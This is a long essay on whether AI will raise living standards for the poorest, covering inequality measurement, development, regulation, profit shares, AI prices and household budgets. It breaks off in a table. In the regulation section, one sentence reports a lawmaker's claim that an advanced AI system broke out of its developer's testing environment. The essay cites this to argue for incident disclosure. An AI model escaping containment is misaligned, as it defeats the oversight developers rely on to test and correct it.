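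In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Auten of the Treasury and Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation find that the richest Americans' share of pre-tax income is lower, and has risen less since 1980, than others had estimated. They also find that larger transfers and more progressive taxes have raised real incomes.

The two teams' estimates of the top share after taxes and transfers differ by five percentage points. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality*, two of those points come from different figures for pre-tax income and three from different treatment of taxes and transfers. The estimates were close in the 1960s but moved apart after a 1986 tax reform, when many owners began to run their companies as pass-through businesses. The profits of these businesses appear on their owners' personal tax returns, so income at the top seemed to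 jump.

Income that people hide from the tax office makes the largest difference. National accounts include an estimate of it, so researchers who want everyone's income to add up to the national total must decide who receives it. If they assign most of it to the rich, the top share rises and everyone else's falls. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* argues that Piketty, Saez and Zucman's method fits recent research on tax evasion better.

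The poorer half's measured share of income also depends on how researchers divide public spending. Suppose people receive 90 in cash, of which the poorer half get 18, and the government spends another 10 on defence. If researchers divide the defence spending equally among everyone, the poorer half receive 5 and end up with 23 percent of the total. If they divide it in proportion to cash income, the poorer half receive 2 and end up with 20 percent. The choice does not change what any family can buy. Equitable Growth says that Auten and Splinter's treatment of such spending and of government deficits significantly raises the poorer half's income and has no empirical basis.

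Transfers in kind, such as public health insurance, cause a different problem. If the government pays $8,000 for a family's medical care and hospitals then raise their prices by a quarter, the family's recorded transfers rise by $2,000, although it receives the same care and can't spend the money on rent. Equitable Growth argues that the growing role of such transfers has eroded the well-being of the poorer half. Insurance still has value to people who would otherwise have none, but $2,000 of insurance is usually worth less to a poor family than $2,000 in cash.

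These choices affect the size of the gain more than its source. If the poorer half's pre-tax income stagnated, as Piketty, Saez and Zucman find, then any gain came from government. Auten and Splinter also attribute much of the gain to taxes and transfers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that less educated Americans' real wages have fallen significantly since 1980, so higher pay at the bottom does not explain the rest of the gain.

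The American record therefore supports the claim that markets together with taxes and transfers can raise incomes at the bottom, but gives little evidence that markets do so alone. Markets may still have contributed to the gain, because a growing economy made the transfers easier to pay for.

### Do the poorest keep pace with the average?

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. A country's average income can rise while its poorest people gain nothing, so economists compare the two directly. They collect household surveys from many countries and years and fit a line such as

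growth of the poorest fifth's income = a + b × growth of average income

If a is zero and b is 1, the poorest fifth typically gain in proportion to everyone else, so growth does not tend to lower their share. If b is 0.5 instead, their percentage gain is half as large, so they are still better off but their share falls.

Even a slope of exactly 1 would leave several questions open. It would describe the typical country, and the United States since 1980 may not be typical. Surveys often measure income after transfers, or household consumption, so the slope can't separate market income from government transfers. It also can't show whether the growth came from liberalising reforms, public investment or something else. And some people in the poorest fifth at the end of a period were not in it at the start.

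The test also makes the link look stronger than it is, because researchers usually calculate the poorest fifth's income by multiplying their share of total income by the average from the same survey. If a survey misses 10 percent of everybody's income, both figures fall by 10 percent, and the poor's income seems to have fallen with the average when neither has changed. Such errors push the slope towards 1.

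A larger difficulty in applying this evidence to AI is that every country in such a sample needed its workers. The line can show what growth did for the poorest when firms had to hire people, but it isn't reliable evidence about growth that comes from machines.

### Selling cheap labour

A $5,000 sewing machine might raise the output of a worker with hand tools by $3,000 a year, while the same amount spent on equipment for an American worker who already has plenty might add only $500 a year. So firms had good reason to build factories where people were poor and wages were low. Trammell and Patel attribute most catch-up growth to this. Poor countries could import existing equipment and methods, which is much easier than inventing them, but they still needed schools and institutions that could put them to use.

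According to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, a poor country usually starts by making clothing, which needs many workers and simple machines, and then moves on to more complicated products. Japan grew faster this way than Britain had, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster than South Korea.

If machines need no workers, the $5,000 machine earns about as much in Ohio as in Bangladesh, so firms lose this reason to build there. Trammell and Patel expect incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. That would stop poor countries from catching up but not make them poorer. If one country has $10,000 of capital per person and another has $300,000, and both grow by 8 percent a year, the first will be about ten times richer after 30 years, but the second will still be 30 times richer than the first. Most of the gain in each country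 would go to the people who own the capital, and the poorest own almost none.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how whole countries could become poorer than they are now. Many developing countries export either cheap labour or raw materials, and AI could reduce the need for both. In a simple version of their model, exporters of raw materials receive a fixed share of world output. Suppose output is 100 and their share is 20 percent. If AI lets manufacturers use fewer materials, output might rise to 130 while the exporters' share falls to 10 percent, so they would receive 13 instead of 20 although the world is 30 percent richer. With a 10 percent share, they would break even only if world output doubled.

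The losing countries could not tax the winners to make up the loss, because the winners would be abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the winners, while other countries could stop catching up or fall back.

Raw materials could become a source of income instead, if AI raised demand for energy and minerals. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But Trammell and Patel point out that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their combined income would stay small. Foreigners also own many of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. The Argument warns that if machines do the mining, a government needs only the legal right to sell the minerals to profit from them. It then has little reason to share the money with its people,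 and rivals have a strong reason to seize power.

Poor people might also lose the option to migrate. Working in a rich country is one of the surest ways for a poor person to earn more, and voters there accept immigrants partly because employers need them. The Argument expects that support to weaken if employers no longer need immigrants.

### Could poor countries grow another way?

Buyers who pay extra for human work would do little to help these countries. As The Argument observes, nobody buys socks because they care about the person who knitted them.

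A better objection, from a reader's comment on the article, is that AI now handles text and images but there is little evidence that robots will soon sew more cheaply than workers in poor countries. The arithmetic gives this some support. Suppose a garment worker costs an employer $2,400 a year and a robot's owner needs to earn 33 percent of its price each year, as in Albrecht's example. Before electricity and repairs, the robot is worth buying only if it costs less than about $7,300 for each worker it replaces, or about $22,000 if it works three shifts. A robot that replaces an American costing $36,000 a year could cost $109,000 even if it works only one shift. Low wages would therefore protect factories in poor countries for some time after American ones had automated. Once robots became cheap enough, workers could keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. Service exports have less protection,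 because AI is already good at the programming and office work that countries such as India and the Philippines sell abroad.

Poor countries might also grow by producing for themselves. The Argument suggests that cheap AI could replace imported experts and make good teaching, health care and planning much cheaper, though its author is not optimistic. Korinek and Stiglitz propose developing agriculture and services, where AI could help people instead of replacing them, and spending public money on schools and infrastructure, which employs people and raises later output.

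Growth for the home market is the most promising reply, because a farmer who gets better advice on planting can sell the extra crop in the next town. But fertiliser, medicines and computer chips mostly come from abroad, and a country needs exports, loans or aid to pay for them. Such growth would probably be slower than growth through exports has been.

Another reader of The Argument thinks that communities could pool their savings, buy a robot, and use its earnings to buy more. That could work if robots were cheap and local people owned them, but richer owners would do the same, so the community would grow without catching up. The poorest also don't have the money for a first robot, though the reader expects donations from rich countries to supply some of it. Donors would have to give machines only once if the owners could reinvest the earnings, whereas they have to give food every year.

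## What light regulation changes

Several poor countries, including China and India, grew quickly after their governments loosened controls on trade and private business. People who want few rules for AI expect a similar result. But governments regulate AI and the economy around it in several ways.

### Kinds of rules

Among rules that apply to AI itself, licences and compulsory tests delay the release of even safe systems, while liability applies after release and only if something goes wrong. Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 million and do $15 million of harm to other people. A developer who never has to pay for the harm will release it. One who has to pay will drop it or, if a $2 million repair would cut the harm to $3 million, make the repair and still earn $5 million.

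Light regulation leaves liability in place, but how far liability covers AI is unsettled. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care had harmed them. The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), as a setback for American AI and the economy. Liability also has a limit, because a company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, even if its system does $500 billion of damage. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore too weak to prevent rare but enormous harms, which is the best argument for testing before release.

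Competition law affects whether buyers benefit from an invention. In Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's model in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a company might find a way to make for $10 what its rival makes for $12. It charges just under $12 and keeps the saving until another company cuts the cost to $8.33 and sells at just under $10, so buyers get each saving one invention late. If the leader can buy the next inventor or shut it out of the market, buyers may never get the leader's saving. Keeping markets open can therefore require rules, such as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants a vote on it, as Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

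Labour law covers hiring, dismissal and workers' representation, and it changes what a person costs an employer relative to a machine. Regulation also covers housing, energy and health care, the sectors where older laws most often apply to AI's output. An AI system can draw plans for a block of flats in an afternoon, but a developer still needs the town's permission to build it.

### The law in late 2026

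Congress has passed no general law on AI models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The states have moved faster, and 38 of them adopted about 100 AI-related laws in 2025, according to MeriTalk. Much of the debate in Washington is over how many of these laws Congress should override. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years but left laws on AI use in place, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Its successor in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. It would also stop states from adding their own duties for developers on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks, according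 to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but they face a Trump administration that prefers a hands-off policy, as McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. The European Union already has a general law, the AI Act, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

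### Do lighter rules raise growth?

The most careful evidence comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. So a firm with 48 employees has less reason to develop a product that would need five more people.

Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets, which they do not control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The researchers estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, which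 lowers annual growth from 1.7 percent to 1.6 percent. After 30 years, income would be about 3 percent lower.

The French rules discouraged only minor inventions, and they shifted innovation toward saving labour. A rule that makes each employee more expensive gives firms a reason to automate, so it can speed up the replacement of the workers it protects. AI also makes the threshold easier to avoid, since a firm with 49 employees can add software agents instead of hiring a fiftieth person.

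These figures include the economic losses from the rules but not the benefits to workers. In an article for a wider audience, Aghion and colleagues accept that the rules could be worthwhile if people value job security extremely highly. Research on laws that protect workers from dismissal has also produced mixed results. Among the studies they cite, one found that such laws increased innovation in American states, while another study of the same changes in state law found lower employment and productivity.

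Rules may help a young industry and hold back an older one. *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (2022) offers preliminary evidence that innovation in American medical products at first sped up as the rules became more complex, but that the relationship later reversed. If that is right, AI companies could gain from some early rules, perhaps because hospitals and banks are more willing to buy a product that someone has checked.

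Studies of whole countries find much larger effects, but it is harder to tell what caused them. In *The Washington consensus works*, Grier and Grier (2021) identified 49 sudden, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom among 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. Reforming countries were about 10 percent richer after five years and 16 percent richer after ten, according to the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets. The ten-year gain is equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, some 15 times the French effect.

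But the index also covers inflation, trade, the courts, taxes and government spending. A country that ended hyperinflation and opened its ports could count as a reformer without changing how it regulated its factories.

The timing of the gains is also uncertain. In the Griers' results, more than half of the gain arrives within five years. The Cato Institute's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* uses a stricter definition of reform and finds 30 episodes, including Poland's after communism and India's in 1991. Growth barely changed at first and then gradually sped up, and the abstract also reports some short-run adjustment costs. Growth fell in African countries that reformed in the 1980s and 1990s and rose only after 2000, according to *Washington consensus reforms and economic performance in sub-Saharan Africa*. The economist William Easterly, who had once declared such reforms a failure, later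 re-examined the record, though he does not claim to show what the reforms caused.

All of these studies measure average income, so they can't show whether the poorest gained. Someone who lost a job in a privatised African firm in 1985 might have waited 15 years or more for growth to return. The studies also describe countries that moved from heavy state control to open markets, a change the United States did not need to make. They are good evidence against fixing prices or forbidding imports, but they give little reason to think that testing the AI models of a few large companies would slow growth much. Laws on AI are too new to have a ten-year record.

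Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. California requires AI developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data, and Representative Trahan's office (2026) cites this as a law that the June draft would override, partly to spare start-ups. If a summary cost $50,000 to prepare, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earned $500,000, but a negligible share for one that earned $10 billion. The FRONTIER Act would instead tie its requirements to how much a company spends on AI research, so that only the biggest have to meet them. The French experience suggests that some companies would deliberately stay just below the threshold. The effect should be small, because an audit costs little compared with the billions that leading developers spend.

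### The cost of delay

Supporters of light regulation often point to what people lose when AI is delayed. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

The loss of income can last much longer than the delay. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 5, and a rule postpones this by one year. Income is then 2.9 percent lower than it would have been without the rule, for as long as the fast growth continues. If the fast growth lasted only ten years, the delayed economy would catch up in the eleventh. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to speed up growth permanently.

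Accidents can also cause delay. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy's last reactors closed in 1990, although the accident had happened in the Soviet Union. If an AI disaster led governments to halt the technology for five years, then at the same growth rates income would be 13.5 percent lower afterwards. A rule that causes a short delay can leave income higher overall if it makes such a halt less likely.

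| Delay caused by the rule | Later income lower by | Cut in the chance of a five-year halt needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.7% | about 5 percentage points |
| 1 year | 2.9% | about 21 percentage points |
| 3 years | 8.3% | about 62 percentage points |

The table shows that a three-month test needs a fairly modest benefit to justify it and that a three-year licensing process needs an implausibly large one. It can't show which rules are worth having, because nobody knows how likely a halt is. It also leaves out the harm the accident itself would do.

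Delays from repeated tests accumulate only if work on the next model has to wait. If every model spends three months in testing while its developer works on the next one, the whole series arrives three months late, however many models there are. An order that stops a company from using a model internally could hold up work on the next one. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would allow such orders when there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days and final ones would usually last up to 90, though the government could renew them. Other companies could carry on meanwhile, so the economy would lose less than the table suggests.

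The same reasoning applies to lives. If new AI-designed drugs would save 100,000 people a year, delaying them for a year would mean 100,000 more deaths. A rule that lowered the chance of a disaster killing 10 million people by one percentage point would save the same number on average. Much of the disagreement about AI safety rules is over whether they would reduce the risk by that much, and data on past growth or drug approvals provide little help in estimating this. The two sides are also often talking about different systems. A test for the most powerful general models would delay a program that reads X-rays only if the program relied on one of those models.

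### Trust and the harm that companies don't pay for

When a company causes an accident, its careful competitors lose customers too. Each company therefore has too little reason to protect the whole industry's reputation, just as it has too little reason to avoid harm it doesn't have to pay for. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret (Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that can keep incidents secret have less reason to prevent them.

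Americans already distrust the industry. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. It isn't clear how much of this distrust comes from weak rules. A letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) also mentions young people who can't find a first job, rising energy bills and farmers who fear that data centres will take their water, and audits of AI models would not address any of these problems.

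Distrust can still lead to much heavier rules. In his letter, Hickenlooper suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control, and Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI. Investors seem to take the possibility seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms and connects the fall with the new Congress. But Reuters also reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026), so the fall is weak evidence of what regulation would cost.

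This gives companies that want light regulation a reason to accept some rules now. The argument is stronger for public reporting and outside tests, which let people see whether an AI system is safe, than for licences, which can be used to keep out new competitors.

### Which rules reach the poorest

Rules for the most powerful models mainly affect how fast AI advances. A poor family would hardly notice if a new model arrived three months late, because the tutoring or medical programs that would help it now don't need the newest model. Such a family would suffer more than most in a disaster, since it has no savings. Slower automation would give people who live on wages more time to change jobs, and governments more time to arrange payments to them, but prices would fall later.

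Rules on housing, energy and health care affect the poorest more directly. A household that spends $2,000 a month might spend $1,000 of it on rent and $20 on software. It would save $10 a month if AI halved the price of software, and $100 if the town let developers build enough flats to lower rents by 10 percent.

Health care is a harder case because many of its rules also protect patients. Suppose a clinic visit costs $100, of which $60 pays for 15 minutes of a doctor's time. If an AI system does most of the work and the doctor spends three minutes checking it, the visit costs about $52. Without a doctor, it would cost about $40. A rule that requires the check adds $12, which may be a fair price for catching errors. A rule that requires the full 15 minutes adds $60, and only the doctor clearly gains from most of that. Where there is no doctor, the alternative to the AI system is no care,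 so requiring a doctor could do harm in a remote village even if the same rule seems sensible in Boston.

Energy rules affect the poor through both wages and bills. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the average wage depended heavily on how quickly investors could supply new capital. Permits for power stations and grid connections help determine that speed, so faster approval could do more for wages than lighter rules on AI models would. Household bills depend partly on who pays for the new lines. If a utility spends $500 million to connect data centres and spreads the cost over a million households, each pays $500, which is a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Requiring the data centres to pay instead would add regulation but benefit the poorest households.

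Labour law misses many of the poorest people because they work for firms too small for rules like the French ones to apply, or have no employer. Competition law and liability protect poor buyers only if somebody enforces them. A family that can't cover a $100 expense can't afford to sue an AI company, so a regulator or a group lawsuit has to do it for them. Without that enforcement, light regulation would protect these families little better than no regulation.

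## Who captures the value: prices and profits

If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, it can help a poor family without a lawsuit. Andreessen argues that it does, citing an estimate that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create.

### Where the 2 percent comes from

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) examines how much of the gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001 went to American businesses outside farming, and how much went to buyers through lower prices. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return for the money it invests and the risk it takes.

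Nobody can observe these profits directly, so Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth. When businesses found ways to produce more from the same labour and capital, their margins widened slightly, and he used the size of that widening to estimate how much of the saving they kept. His eight estimates of the share kept in an innovation's first year ranged from about 6 to 10 percent, and he settled on 7. He assumed that this share then shrinks by 20 percent a year as rivals copy the idea and patents expire, a rate consistent with how long companies keep renewing their patents.

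Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, about $2.60 a year after five years and less than $1 after ten, while the $100 saving continues. To add up all the years, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3 percent a year and that future money loses 10 percent of its value for each year of waiting. A simple formula comes close to his result:

share kept = a × (r − g) / (r − g + d)

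Here a is the first-year share, d the yearly erosion, r the discount rate and g the growth rate. If a is 7 percent, the innovator keeps 1.8 percent of the total value. If a is 8.3 percent, the average of the eight estimates, the formula gives the 2.2 percent that Nordhaus published. His other assumptions produce figures between 1.3 and 3.3 percent.

Andreessen rounds Nordhaus's estimate to 2 percent, which leaves 98 percent for everyone else, and calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The arithmetic is fair, but the 2 percent covers less than he implies because it leaves out the normal return on capital. If investors need 10 percent a year and a $10 billion data centre earns them $1 billion, its owners have made no Schumpeterian profit. In 2000, near the end of the period Nordhaus studied, owners received more than a third of what American businesses produced. His figure therefore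 doesn't measure how income is divided between workers and owners.

The figure is also an average across very different industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farmers became far more productive without becoming especially profitable.

The figure also doesn't show which buyers gain. A price cut saves the most money for the people who spend the most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) reports that households in the top fifth by income spent an average of $159,512 in 2025, and those in the bottom fifth spent $37,935. If all prices fell by the same percentage, $39 of every $100 saved would go to the top fifth and $9 to the bottom fifth.

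### Could the owners of AI keep more?

Nordhaus used his estimate to explain why investors had been wrong about the technology boom of the late 1990s, when the value of American computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. He calculated that faster innovation justified a rise of only about $410 billion if those companies initially kept the usual 7 percent of the gains. New firms could enter the industry easily, and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. By 2004 some online encyclopaedias were free, whereas twenty years earlier a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had needed many scholars and editors.

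AI software is also cheap to copy, but the chips that run it are not, so the owners of computing power might keep a larger share than software companies did, and for longer. The same formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect.

| Share kept in the first year | Yearly erosion | Share of the total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 5% | 29% |

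Buyers receive most of the value even in the last row. But the formula ignores the workers whom the technology displaces.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country whose firms buy AI from a single foreign supplier. Suppose the insurer whose clerks cost $5 a claim can replace them with AI that costs its supplier $1 a claim. If several suppliers compete, the price falls to about $1 and the insurer's customers eventually save $4. A single supplier can charge almost as much as the clerks would cost. As other insurers dismiss their clerks, wages fall, and clerks might now do the work for $3 a claim, so the supplier has to charge slightly less than that to stop insurers from hiring them back. Customers save about $2, the supplier keeps the other $2, and the clerks lose their jobs in both cases.

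In this model, a somewhat higher price for AI brings back no jobs because firms use AI for the whole task or not at all, whereas a more expensive machine usually protects the workers it competes with. Displaced workers have lower wages and also pay more for what AI produces than they would if suppliers competed. The supplier can also charge each firm a flat fee for access, which keeps small firms out and leaves buyers with less choice. If a government caps either the price or the access fee, the supplier can raise the other.

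Athey and Scott Morton's model best fits a country without AI companies of its own, since the profits leave the country. In the United States the profits would stay but go mainly to shareholders. They don't estimate any of this from data, and their assumption of a single supplier is extreme. They point out that open models, which anyone can download and run, could limit what suppliers charge. In December 2026 the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. A supplier can therefore charge a high price for its newest abilities but would struggle to charge one for last year's.

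### Prices and profits so far

The price of using AI models has fallen very fast. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses data on the cheapest model available on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, at each level of test performance. For the same performance, the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also gave longer answers, so the price of a complete answer fell by less, about 94 percent a year.

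Test scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is, and when prices fall, customers often buy better models instead of spending less. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose 142 percent in 2025 despite falling prices. They also think prices could fall more slowly, or even rise, once AI can replace workers broadly, because buyers would then compare the price of AI with a wage instead of with last year's AI. If they are right, the recent price falls are weak evidence about prices when AI can do most jobs.

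Anthropic's finances changed quickly between 2025 and 2026. It lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). In the last quarter of that year, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in more than $2 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and operating profit was $1.62 billion before non-cash items such as staff shares. While Anthropic was spending more than it took in, its investors paid for part of what its users received, so prices from that time may have been too low to last.

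Much of the money goes to the companies that own the computers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in second-quarter revenue on computing. It has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and it can't cancel about 70 percent of them. A large part of those payments will cover costs and the normal return on capital, so even very large incomes for data-centre owners could leave Nordhaus's figure at 2 percent.

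The stock market offers another test. In October 2026, Tully put Anthropic's expected value at $1.8 to $2 trillion. If the company kept only 2.2 percent of the value it created, it would have to create $80 to $90 trillion, almost three years of American output. This overstates the total somewhat, because part of the company's value comes from its cash and normal returns. Still, investors must expect either that AI will produce very large gains for the public or that Anthropic will keep far more than 2 percent of them. They could also be repeating the mistake of the 1990s.

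### What people would want for giving up AI

Many people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of their value to users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated that value in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who accepted at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average consumer surplus.

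In March 2026 the mean value per user was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11.40. The researchers multiplied the mean by 12 months and 115 million users to get $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, an online update by Nguyen, one of the researchers, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

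The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority of people value AI very highly. If five users would want $1, $3, $11, $100 and $500 to give up AI, the median is $11 and the mean is $123. In the survey, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and people who used AI regularly valued it far more than those who rarely did. If every user valued AI as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The larger figure correctly measures the total benefit, but the median, about $138 a year, is a better guide to whether most people gain much.

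Both figures are uncertain. The study capped each person's valuation at $500. If the people who refused that amount would have wanted $1,000, the total would be around $255 billion. On the other hand, the question was hypothetical, and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Only a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, and employers paid for some of those.

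The researchers compare the surplus with companies' worldwide revenue from consumers, which they put at $14.2 billion for 2025, and conclude that users keep most of the value. The surplus is for 2026 and the revenue leaves out what businesses pay, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds. Competition probably explains why users keep so much. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude put similar values on having AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. A company that charged $100 a month would lose most of its users to a free rival, even though the average user would want more than that to give up AI altogether. If the free rivals disappeared, the remaining companies could take much of this surplus.

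Richer respondents to the survey were slightly less willing to give up AI, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance after adjusting for how much people used it. That is encouraging, because $138 a year means more to a household that lives on $18,000 than to one that lives on $286,000. But the survey included only people who already used AI. Just 9 percent of them had a household income of $25,000 or less, and 56 percent had at least a bachelor's degree.

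Poorer households have also been slower to start using ChatGPT. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* describes one co-author's study of Americans' browsing records. ChatGPT made households an estimated 76 to 176 percent more efficient at online chores such as looking for a job or booking travel, though the figures depend on assumptions about how people use spare time. Younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster, and the gap has, if anything, widened. The basic version is free, so price can't be the main obstacle.

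### What the poorest fifth buy

The lowest-income fifth of American households spent an average of $35,046 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2025). The table combines that total with spending changes that Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report for the bureau and with the transport figure in FRED's *Expenditures*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

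| Spending in 2024 | Poorest fifth | Share of their budget | Share for all households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, including energy bills | about $14,700 | 42% | 33% |
| Food | about $5,500 | 16% | 13% |
| Transport | $5,105 | 15% | 17% |
| Health care | about $3,400 | 10% | 8% |
| Entertainment | about $1,300 | 4% | 5% |
| Education | about $800 | 2% | 2% |

This group spends about twice its income, so some of these households must be living on savings, loans or help from relatives. The group therefore isn't quite the same as the poorest people.

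AI currently lowers the cost of text, images, software and advice, which make up little of the poorest fifth's budgets. If it halved what they spend on education and entertainment, they would save about $1,070 a year, or 3 percent, and a 7 percent rise in housing costs would cancel that. In 2025, average spending on rented homes rose 10.8 percent across all households. Free tutoring or legal advice can be worth a lot to a family that never bought either, but it doesn't free up money for rent. A 1 percent rise in housing costs would take $147 a year from the poorest fifth, slightly more than the value the median user places on a year of AI.

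Health care should be more promising, because AI can do diagnosis and paperwork. But about two-thirds of what American households spend on health goes to insurance, so cheaper diagnosis lowers their bills only if insurers pass on the saving.

The poorest households may gain more from the AI that companies buy than from the AI they use themselves. If office work accounts for a tenth of the price of everything except housing, and AI halves the cost of that work, a household in the poorest fifth could save about $1,000 a year. It would get the whole saving only if both the AI suppliers and the shops faced strong competition, so the number of companies selling AI matters even to poor families that have never used a chatbot.

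Recent history is a reason for caution. Computing became much cheaper over the past two decades, yet the prices of housing, transport, health care and child care rose much faster than other prices, according to *Squeezing the Budget* (2026) by the National Women's Law Center, which campaigns for women and families. Bank of America Institute's *Inside consumers' wallets* (2025) finds that lower-income households face the highest inflation and that shelter has been the most persistent cause of rising costs.

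### What robots would change

Robots that could do physical work would affect much more of a poor household's budget, and could make an especially large difference to the cost of care. Suppose a family pays someone $20 an hour to look after a grandfather for ten hours a week, or $10,400 a year. The $100,000 robot in Albrecht's example must earn $33,000 a year. If it worked 16 hours a day for different families, it would cost them about $5.65 an hour before electricity and repairs, and this family would pay about $2,900 a year. If only one company sold such robots, though, it could charge $19 an hour and still undercut the human carer.

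Robots would make less difference to transport, because most people already drive themselves and don't pay a driver. They would save money if driverless taxis were cheap enough to replace their cars, along with the repairs and insurance. Robots could cut the cost of cooking and delivering food, but the poorest fifth spend about 70 percent of their food money on groceries, and farms in rich countries already need few workers.

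Housing matters most and is the hardest to predict. Suppose a new flat costs $300,000, with $200,000 going to construction and $100,000 to land. If robots halve the construction cost, the flat could sell for $200,000. But if developers may build in only a few places, they will bid against each other for the land, and its price could rise to $200,000. The flat would then cost as much as before, and the landowner would capture the entire saving. So robots would lower rents much more in places that allow plenty of new building.

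The same robots would compete for work with many of the poorest people. Income in the bottom fifth rose 6.8 percent in 2024, which Meyers and colleagues attribute to a 9 percent rise in earnings from work and an increase in Social Security payments. A retired couple who live on Social Security would get cheaper care and lose no wages. Their former care worker would also find meals and repairs cheaper, but might have no wages to buy them.

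## How the answer changes with the measure of quality of life

The retired couple and their former care worker could disagree about whether living standards had risen, because the answer depends on whose lives we consider and what we measure in them.

### One scenario by nine measures

Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 is a good test because GDP grows much faster than pay in it. The table shows the results of Korinek and colleagues' model for each measure, compared with an economy without AI.

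| Measure | What it counts | Extreme scenario in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | What the economy produces | +32.4% |
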